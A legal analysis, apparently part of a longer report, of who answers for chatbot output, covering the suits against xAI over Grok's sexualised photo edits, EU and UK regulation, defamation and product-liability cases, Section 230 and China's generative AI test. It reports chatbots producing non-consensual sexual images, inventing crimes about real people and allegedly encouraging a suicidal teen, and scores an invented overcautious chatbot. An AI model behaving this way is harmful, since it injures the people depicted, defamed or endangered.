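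Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, plus any profits the companies made from the violations. The total depends on how the court counts them. If the court counts only a handful of misleading statements, xAI would pay very little, but a million violations would cost it $2.5 billion.

Both suits rely heavily on investigative journalism, so the states have yet to show from the companies' own records what people at xAI intended. They will probably also have to answer free-speech defences and claims to the immunity that US law gives online platforms.

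### What xAI knew and controlled

The user chose the photo and the request, but xAI controlled nearly everything else. It supplied the model, wrote its instructions, decided who could use the editing feature and posted the results from Grok's own account, on a network with the same owner. Unlike a camera maker, xAI acted more like a print shop that retouches a woman's photo at a stranger's request and displays the result in its own window. The stranger has done wrong, but few people would excuse the shop.

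xAI also had plenty of warning before the launch. Apps that undress people in photos had existed since at least 2019. In January 2024 fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the network temporarily blocked searches for her name. Microsoft had only other companies' experience to learn from when it released Tay, but X had suffered this kind of abuse itself. According to Virginia, most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent such images, which suggests that xAI could have done the same.

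Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year.

xAI's conduct after the launch is harder to defend. AI Forensics published its findings on 5 January, and Ofcom contacted X the same day. xAI imposed its first restriction three or four days later. At CCDH's average rate, Grok would have made about 800,000 more sexualised images in three days. In July 2025, xAI had stopped all of Grok's text replies on the day Grok praised Hitler, so the company knew how to switch off a feature while it investigated the problem.

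All this is good evidence that xAI was reckless, but weaker evidence for Jones's claim that the lack of safeguards was deliberate. xAI plainly wanted Grok to make sexual images, but many of those are lawful, and Musk's bikini posts suggest that he thought the edits were funny. But French prosecutors think Musk may have encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Intent should affect how severely a court punishes xAI, but xAI shares the blame either way, because it could see what people were doing with Grok and left it running for days.

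xAI's argument is at its best in the South Carolina case, if the facts are as it alleges. When someone works hard to defeat a reasonable safeguard, more of the blame is his. But the stranger who wrote "put her in a bikini" under a wedding photo did not defeat anything. He used the feature as xAI had built it, and most of the January images seem to have come from plain requests of that sort.

### What European and British law requires of X

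European and British laws require large platforms to plan for users who behave badly. Regulators therefore don't have to decide whether the user or the company made an image, and a platform can't use the user's request as a defence.

| Regulator | What it is investigating | Position in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Open since 26 January, no decision | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
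| Ofcom | Whether X met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content | Open since 12 January, no provisional decision | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

Neither regulator had fined X over the images. The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 for separate breaches and accepted its proposed remedies for those in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

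Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act give very large online platforms such as X extra duties (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). X must identify serious risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm connected with gender-based violence, and take measures to reduce them. Before it adds a feature that greatly changes those risks, it must assess the feature separately and send the European Commission a report. The Commission's investigation of Grok covers both duties (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*).

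Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a closely related system, though X might argue that it is a separate product that did not belong in the reports. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, X was already in breach before anyone used Grok to alter a photo.

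The Commission may still take a long time to decide. It would next publish preliminary findings, and X could reply before a final decision. In its case against Meta over scam adverts, the Commission reached that stage on 3 December, more than two and a half years after opening the case (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle adds that US officials are pressing the EU to enforce the Digital Services Act less.

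Britain's Online Safety Act also regulates a platform's systems rather than individual posts. X must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds, which include intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It must swiftly remove such content once it becomes aware of it. Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March 2026 through accounts the regulator managed, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

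Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains why the regulator narrowed its case on 14 October. Ofcom had found that accounts without age assurance could reach age-restricted pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed the fault, which was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom dropped its questions about protecting children from pornography to concentrate on illegal content. It made no finding on whether X had met the duties it dropped from the case, and promised another update before the end of the year.

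The British Act has a large gap in its coverage of chatbots. It covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography falls outside the Act. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces.

Ofcom says it cannot investigate the standalone Grok app for creating illegal images, although it can examine whether a service that produces pornography checks its users' ages. If a man uses the app to make a fake nude of his neighbour and posts it on X, X's duties under the Online Safety Act apply. He can be prosecuted whether he posts the image or just keeps it on his phone. If he keeps it, British law comes close to xAI's position that the user alone is responsible, but only because Parliament wrote the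 Act with websites and social networks in mind. Britain's data-protection regulator may fill part of the gap. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into X and xAI over the use of people's personal data.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned some AI systems that create such images, whether or not anyone shares the results. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives the date. The ban is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reproduces much of the wording.

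Its first part covers systems that produce or alter lifelike pictures, video or sound to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or to show that person in a sexual act, without their explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, informed and specific to the image, so a woman who posed for a swimwear advert has not agreed to a fake nude. The second part covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

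The ban applies to companies that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to those that use one. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a ban on systems designed to make such images, but the ban's wording refers to what a system generates. The difference matters for a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok, because xAI could say it designed Grok for other things. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. A company that builds those safeguards should therefore be able to keep selling an image generator even if people occasionally misuse it.

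The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so individuals are mostly dealt with under criminal law. The EU has thus put the burden on whoever supplies the tool, which is also where Virginia and Oregon want it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban may not cover many of the images that CCDH counted as sexualised, including those produced in response to the best-known request. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini shows neither sexual activity nor, on an ordinary reading, her intimate parts. Regulators could read the wording more broadly, but nobody has yet tested it.

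The other problem is enforcement, which falls largely to national authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another prohibition when it had not finished enforcing the Digital Services Act. She has a point about images shared on X, because that Act deals with the risks of such online services, but a small app that makes fake nudes for one user at a time would largely escape it.

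### Violated people and offended readers

The Grok scandal is a weaker reason for stricter limits on offensive text than it seems, because the person harmed by a sexualised image is usually not the user who requested it. A reader offended by a filthy joke can close the window, but that does not help a woman whose colleagues have seen an altered photo of her.

Fake nudes also differ from crude text in whose consent matters. An adult can choose to read something crude, but only the woman pictured can agree to a fake nude of herself.

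A provider can therefore justify much stricter limits on these images than on rude text. If it refuses every doubtful request to undress a real person, its users lose very little. The same caution about text would block novelists, patients with embarrassing questions and people who want a joke about their own religion. The January images are also not an argument against explicit stories about invented adults, although OpenAI's investors seem to have worried about both at once.

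The conclusions about xAI's own role also apply to text. xAI wrote the instructions behind both Grok's hateful posts of July 2025 and the images, and it could have tested the product before either incident. Both times, the output appeared in a public feed, where people who had not asked for it could see it. A user's request does not excuse the provider in either case, though the provider bears more responsibility when the result is a sexual image of a real person.

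Sexual text about a real person has features of both altered photos and fiction. Will Stancil, the Minnesota politician, did not consent to appear in the rape fantasies that Grok wrote about him, so his objection is as good as that of a woman in an altered photo. The EU's new ban probably does not help him, because it covers realistic images, video, audio and "similar material", which is unlikely to include a story.

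## Court cases on who answers for a chatbot's words

Most hateful speech is legal in the United States, so people who sue there over a chatbot's words usually need a legal ground other than offence. They have sued for defamation over false statements and under product-liability law over dangerous design. American courts have not settled who is responsible for a chatbot's words in either kind of case. Two German courts, however, have held xAI and Google responsible for false statements that their AI systems wrote.

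### Offensive but lawful

In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the leading American case on outrageous speech, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against a father who had sued members of the Westboro Baptist Church for causing him emotional distress. They had picketed near the funeral of his son Matthew Snyder, a marine, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". The signs dealt mainly with matters of public concern, and the majority did not want jurors to award damages just because they found such speech outrageous.

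The First Amendment does not protect a few categories of speech, such as true threats, obscenity and incitement. Speech is incitement only if the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. If a person had posted Grok's praise of Hitler, none of these categories would clearly apply. Defamation law does not help much either, since a claimant must normally show that a statement was about them in particular. A post calling Jews dishonest is about millions of people, so no single Jewish reader can sue over it.

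Many other countries punish some hateful speech. In Germany, inciting hatred against a racial or religious group can lead to five years in prison, and French prosecutors are investigating Grok over Holocaust denial. But these offences generally require a person to have acted deliberately. A user who requests a racist leaflet and hands it out is an obvious defendant, but if a chatbot writes the same text unprompted, prosecutors have to find someone at the company who intended or knowingly allowed it.

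Companies are easier to hold liable for discriminatory content, even in the United States, because laws on jobs and housing regulate what businesses do. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants, for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Workday's software is not a chatbot, but similar reasoning could apply to a chatbot that advises managers to pass over women.

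### Walters v. OpenAI

Defamation is a false statement of fact that reaches someone other than its subject and damages the subject's reputation. In the United States, the claimant usually must also prove fault. A private person must generally show at least negligence, but a public figure must prove "actual malice". This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and it does not require spite.

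In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the gun-news site AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group. Walters was not a party to the suit, and nobody had accused him of this. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters complained that ChatGPT had made him the defendant in a case that did not exist.

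Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia the following month. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that defended OpenAI, calls the suit the first defamation case against a generative AI company over its system's output. The court at first refused to dismiss it, but on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

One ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact. The judge, quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), said ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes got facts wrong. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he gave it. Riehl never published the accusation, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that he admitted he had not believed it.

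Riehl, though, was unusually well informed, because he had the real complaint and could compare it with the summary. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant has nothing similar to check and may quietly choose somebody else. The ruling is therefore weaker authority for the idea that a general warning protects a provider from every reader's mistake. A newspaper could hardly escape liability by printing a notice on each page that some of its stories are false.

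Walters, a public figure, also lost on fault, because Cason found neither negligence nor actual malice. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it invented facts. But OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters offered no expert evidence in reply. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts did not make OpenAI reckless about this particular answer, because Walters did not show that anyone there could have known it would probably be false.

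These tests of fault favour providers much more than the foreseeability standard that Miller and colleagues proposed after Tay. A provider that can show it worked seriously on accuracy has a good defence, even if its model often defames people.

Finally, Walters accepted that he had suffered no actual loss. The only person who read the claim had not believed it. Each of these grounds counted against him, so the case gives little guidance on how a court would treat a false accusation that thousands of people read and believed.

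### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has a stronger case than Walters in one respect, because he says he repeatedly told the companies about the false statements. He sued Meta in April 2025. According to Fortune, he alleged that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, accused him of Holocaust denial and said he had pleaded guilty to a crime. He said that Meta later blocked answers about his name, but that it still came up in news stories and users could then ask for more.

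Meta settled in August 2025 and hired Starbuck to advise it on "ideological and political bias", according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. No court ruled on his claims. The same article reports that, as of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

Starbuck sued Google that October, seeking $15 million. He listed 22 statements from the previous two months, including that he had shot a man in the leg, abused an ex-wife who does not exist and been convicted of assault in 2001. Google does not contend that any of them is true. He also says that in 2023 Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, would argue for his execution when asked. That is the most offensive output in his complaint, but it is not among the 22 statements, and defamation law fits it poorly because a view about what somebody deserves is not a false statement of fact.

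On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge let *Starbuck v. Google LLC* proceed (Adams, 2026). She had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations for the moment and ask only whether he could possibly win. Google had assumed, for this stage alone, that AI output can be defamatory. The judge left the novel legal questions for later (Claims Journal, 2026).

Google relied on *Walters* and its own warnings to users. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence of what the user knew and which warnings appeared. She had no such evidence about Google's warnings. She also pointed out that Delaware law does not require anyone to have believed the statement, which removes one of the obstacles Walters faced.

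What Google knew will matter most. Starbuck complained publicly on X in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements came after those letters. If the people at Google responsible for its chatbot knew it was falsely saying that Starbuck had committed crimes and did nothing, a court could reasonably call that reckless.

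He still has to prove it, with clear and convincing evidence about the individuals responsible, not just about Google as a company. Adams had not seen the letters. Google could also argue that a complaint about one false accusation gives no warning of the next, since a model that stops mentioning a riot may invent a shooting. That defence is reasonable for a single correction but weakens as complaints accumulate. A provider that cannot make its model accurate about someone can at least try to stop it answering questions about that person, as Meta apparently did.

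Two other parts of the complaint are much less convincing because they rely on the chatbot's own account, and Google's logs should be far better evidence. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot that he otherwise calls a liar. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias sensational but refused to rule it out before seeing evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also discusses the theory.

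Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI-written search summary that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says the summary lost it customers. It could have an easier case than either man, because it will not have to prove actual malice to establish liability if the court treats it as a private claimant. Lambert reports that in 2025 the parties were still arguing over whether a state or federal court should hear the case.

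### Two German rulings against providers

German courts have been quicker to treat AI output as the provider's own statement. The first of these rulings concerned Grok, which told an X user on 6 August 2025 that Campact, a German campaign group, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any federal money. Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI not to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

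xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on an account that it ran. It added that readers would not discount them because software had written them. Grok itself described its answers as based on facts, so readers would give them particular weight. The order is only interim, and the court made it without an oral hearing. But its reasoning applies directly to a chatbot that posts in public, and it leaves xAI little room to blame the user who asked the question.

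A Munich court examined the matter in more detail in a case about Google's AI Overviews, which are search summaries rather than a chatbot but also answer questions in sentences written by a model. When someone searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, the summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps. It had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. None of the pages it linked to made that connection.

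In LG München I (2026), the court held on 28 May that these were Google's own statements, because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence how it worked. The court also worried that the publisher might have no remedy if Google were not responsible, since the publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites for a claim none of them had made.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a statement does not become lawful because readers could disprove it with further research. It added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every source themselves. This is a good answer to providers that advertise a product as convenient and then argue in court that users should know it is unreliable. The court also rejected Google's claim to the protections EU law gives companies that host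 other people's content.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* notes that the ruling is a preliminary order from a regional court and does not bind other courts. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

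Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a case with different facts. A perfume maker objected to AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of its scents. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court held that Google had not itself used the perfume maker's trademarks, because the text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a search result. A provider therefore faces more legal risk when its model adds information that no source contained.

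The contrast with *Walters* is smaller than it looks, partly because the claimants sought different remedies. Walters wanted money and had to prove fault, while the German claimants wanted an order to stop the statements, which German law grants without fault. The Munich court also found that the summary itself gave no sign of being unreliable, whereas ChatGPT had shown Riehl several warnings. Even so, a person in Walters's position would probably do better in Munich, at least if he wanted a correction more than compensation.

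A business that puts a chatbot on its website may have to answer for what it says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The claim was for careless misinformation, not an insult, but the same defence would be unlikely to succeed for a bank whose chatbot abused a customer.

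### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters, including one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that a chatbot had used sexually suggestive language with him and asked whether he "had a plan" for suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which she said had helped develop the technology.

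Her main claim was that the app was a defective product. Under product-liability law, a manufacturer can be responsible for an injury caused by an unreasonably dangerous design or inadequate warnings. This law developed for things like cars and ladders, and American courts have usually refused to apply it to the ideas in a book or a song. In the 1980s, for example, a California court dismissed a lawsuit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by parents who blamed one of his songs for their son's suicide.

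On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let the product claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. Garcia could challenge the design decision not to check users' ages without asking a jury to condemn any particular sentence. The distinction is useful but hard to maintain, because Garcia also objected to characters that seemed human and encouraged attachment, and a chatbot does that almost entirely through its words.

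Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which Futurism notes is difficult to make when the person who suffered the distress has died. But she let claims against Google proceed and refused to throw out the case on free-speech grounds. WUFT (2025) reports that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

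Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project called the decision "truly historic". But the ruling was preliminary and did not establish that the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories like this might give claimants false hope, but added that they might also lead to enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry.

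In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before a jury heard the evidence. They did not disclose the terms. No appeals court had ruled on Conway's reasoning by then. Her decision does not bind other judges, and no 2026 ruling appears to have clearly adopted or rejected what she wrote about speech.

The next test may be a widow's suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replied that the First Amendment did not shield OpenAI from the suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting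 Suit*).

Product liability law does little for someone a chatbot has merely offended. Garcia sued over a death, but an adult disgusted by a chatbot's racist joke has usually suffered no injury that this area of law recognises, even if a better filter would have blocked the joke.

### Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's provider

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta. The rule also lets a service moderate posts without becoming responsible for those it leaves up.

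Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's provider depends on the word "another". The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. When a model composes a false accusation, its provider seems to be at least partly responsible for creating it. Nolan Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section, agrees that it doesn't protect AI companies in such cases. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the court did not rule on the point.

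Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, has argued for protecting providers because the output depends "entirely" on the user's instructions, so users should be responsible for it, according to GZERO Media. Her argument fits Tay's "repeat after me" posts, in which users supplied every word, but it fits *Walters* poorly, because Riehl asked for a summary of a real lawsuit and did nothing to suggest embezzlement. And because the law says "in part", a provider could still be responsible for output that the user helped create.

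Another argument is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. Daily Journal answers that this should fail when the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that people also form sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and can still be sued for libel. The argument is stronger when a chatbot accurately quotes a named website, since the words then clearly come from another source.

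There are also practical reasons to give providers some protection. A provider that faced a lawsuit over every mistake might make its chatbot refuse to discuss any living person, and defending even the suits it would win might bankrupt a small company. Reason reports that Miers also thinks liability is hard to justify when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets round them. That limit is sensible, but a court could apply it by asking whether the company was at fault, without pretending that the user wrote the whole reply.

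A 2008 case about flatmates shows how courts divide responsibility. The website Roommates.com required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them accordingly. A federal appeals court held that the site had helped to develop this content and so had no protection for it, but that it kept its protection for a box in which users could write whatever they liked. The site later won the case because housing law did not cover the choice of a flatmate. A chatbot that adds "no children" to an advert without being asked has contributed more to the exclusion than that questionnaire did.

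No court seems to have decided directly whether Section 230 covers an answer that a chatbot composes. OpenAI did not rely on it in *Walters*, nor did Character Technologies in *Garcia* or Google in its motion against Starbuck. The closest rulings involve other uses of AI. Crowell & Moring describe a 2024 decision that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. But in two cases against Meta, judges thought Section 230 might not cover using AI to improve or rewrite adverts. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter say that if other courts follow the more recent case, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), platforms could lose protection for adverts that their own AI tools produce.

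These decisions are consistent. A platform that uses AI to remove a racist post is still dealing with another person's words, whereas one that uses AI to write an advert has contributed words of its own, and a chatbot's reply is much more like the advert.

Even where Section 230 applies, it may now save companies less money. Masnick and Beadon report in *Section 230* that on 10 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. They regard this as a serious loss because they think the law's main benefit was to end weak cases early. Claimants have also learned to avoid the issue by framing their cases differently, a shift described by Quinn Emanuel. Garcia's complaint, for example, was about the design of an app.

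### Whose speech the output is

The First Amendment matters more for hateful output than for defamation. A state cannot punish protected speech merely for being contemptuous, although false statements about individuals can still lead to damages. If a chatbot's words are not speech, a state might be able to ban insults from chatbots that it could never ban from people. Providers can argue for protection based on their own rights or their users' rights.

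The first argument is that the provider is the speaker. People at the company choose the training data and write the content standards, much as an editor decides what a newspaper will print. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that Character Technologies compared its chatbots to video game characters. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the First Amendment protects video games. But somebody normally writes a game character's lines, while nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentences Setzer read.

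The comparison fits a company's general rules better. OpenAI's decision that its models should not produce hateful content expresses a view, and so did xAI's instruction to be "politically incorrect". A provider would have a strong objection if a government ordered it to change such a rule because of the view it expresses. But a company that claims a reply as its own speech will find it harder to argue under Section 230, in another case, that somebody else supplied it. It also becomes the obvious party to sue if the reply is false.

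An argument based on users' right to receive speech doesn't require identifying a speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The readers' rights were enough to decide the case, whatever rights the foreign authors had. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", though she would not yet say that the output was speech.

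This argument supports giving an adult the explicit story or tasteless joke they want, because it protects the person who chose to have the conversation. It gives less support to a chatbot in a public feed, where many readers did not choose to see its posts.

Some argue that a chatbot's output is nobody's speech because a model has no beliefs to express. In a 2024 case about social networks, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a person has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to determine what counts. A chatbot's reply can be even further from any human decision. The Munich court denied free-speech protection to AI-generated statements because an algorithm had produced them, according to Security Management.

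Free-speech groups find this position dangerous. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that the question matters greatly because people use AI to communicate, find information and create knowledge. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argued that Conway was wrong. If output were not speech, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise the president and claim that this was not censorship. The users' right to receive information is a good defence against that threat, and it doesn't require treating a chatbot as a person or every reply as its maker's opinion.

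Free-speech protection would not have automatically ended Garcia's case, although the company argued that it should. According to AEI, the company's lawyers pointed out that courts had often dismissed claims that media companies' speech had led a young person to suicide. But a chatbot responds to a particular child, while a song is the same for every listener and its singer cannot notice when one of them is in danger. A court could treat the chatbot's answers as speech and still require the company to check ages or interrupt conversations about suicide, as long as it did not punish the company for the views expressed.

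### The legal grounds compared

| Legal ground | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Is offence alone enough? | Leading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation (US) | A false, damaging statement of fact about the claimant reached someone else, usually with negligence; for a public figure, with actual malice | No | *Walters v. OpenAI*, won by OpenAI |
| Rights of personality (Germany) | The provider made or adopted an untrue, damaging statement; no fault needed for an order to stop | No | LG Hamburg, against xAI over Grok |
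| Product liability (US) | A defect in the design or warnings caused an injury | No | *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress (US) | Outrageous conduct, intentional or reckless, caused severe distress; the First Amendment usually protects speech on public matters | No | *Snyder v. Phelps*, not about a chatbot |
| Discrimination in employment (US) | An employer or its agent treated applicants unlawfully because of a protected characteristic, or used a test that unjustifiably disadvantaged them | No | *Mobley v. Workday*, about screening software |
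| Consumer protection (US states) | A company misled consumers or treated them unfairly | No | Virginia's suit against xAI, undecided |
| Hate-speech offences (Germany, France and others) | Usually, a person deliberately spread content that the law forbids | No, the content must fall within a defined offence | No chatbot conviction; France is investigating Grok's posts |

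## Government standards: China's numerical test and the US order on "woke AI"

Courts usually judge a chatbot's words after someone complains, but China's government sets a test in advance. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must check it against 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all of them. The US government has no such test for public chatbots. But in July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't set a score for either requirement.

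### From China's interim measures to a pass mark

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "socialist core values" and prevent discrimination. Some providers must also carry out a security assessment, but the measures set no pass mark for it. TC260, a government standards committee, set one in February 2024 in its technical document TC260-003, which SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes as setting a clear standard for the assessment.

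TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) required a company registering a service with the authorities to submit a report on its own assessment or hire an outside assessor. If the company did its own assessment, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal checks had to sign the report. Missing a requirement did not automatically disqualify the company, which could show that another measure worked equally well or explain how it planned to comply.

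A national standard with the same title and most of the same numbers followed on 1 November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among its drafters. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* classes it as "recommended", but providers have good reason to follow it because it supports the official registration process for services that can shape public opinion.

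### The 31 risks

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, ethnic hatred, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Damaging someone's reputation or honour, invading their privacy |
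| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

The 31 risks do not include offence as such. A chatbot that swears while explaining a tax form would probably break no rule on the list, but a false and degrading story about a named neighbour could count as damage to reputation, honour or mental health. The discrimination group closely resembles the protected characteristics in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, though the two lists reflect different societies. China's list includes regional origin and occupation, so a joke that everyone from one province is a thief would clearly fail. It omits sexual orientation, but a catch-all for "other types" of discrimination could cover it.

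The first group is the most troubling because it lists harm to the national image alongside ethnic hatred and the promotion of terrorism, which most large providers also forbid. An accurate answer about a famine or a corrupt official could harm a country's image, and the standard's item on national image makes no exception for accurate answers.

### Scoring an invented chatbot

To run the test, a provider first writes three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly:

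- At least 2,000 questions check whether the chatbot's answers contain any of the 31 risks. Each political or discrimination risk needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20.
- At least 500 questions are ones the chatbot should refuse, with at least 20 for each political or discrimination risk.
- At least 500 questions are ones it should answer. They must include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

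The provider then draws random samples. People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions from the first bank, and software also checks at least 1,000. The provider also tests the chatbot on at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The table shows the real pass marks with invented scores.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Invented chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 900 (90%) | 934 | Pass |
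| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 900 (90%) | 921 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 (95%) | 289 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | No more than 15 (5%) | 21 | Fail |

This chatbot fails because it is too cautious. Its provider could loosen the limits, but the chatbot can lose at most four correct refusals without failing another test. If a change removed six wrongful refusals and five correct ones, the chatbot would pass the last test but fail the one above it.

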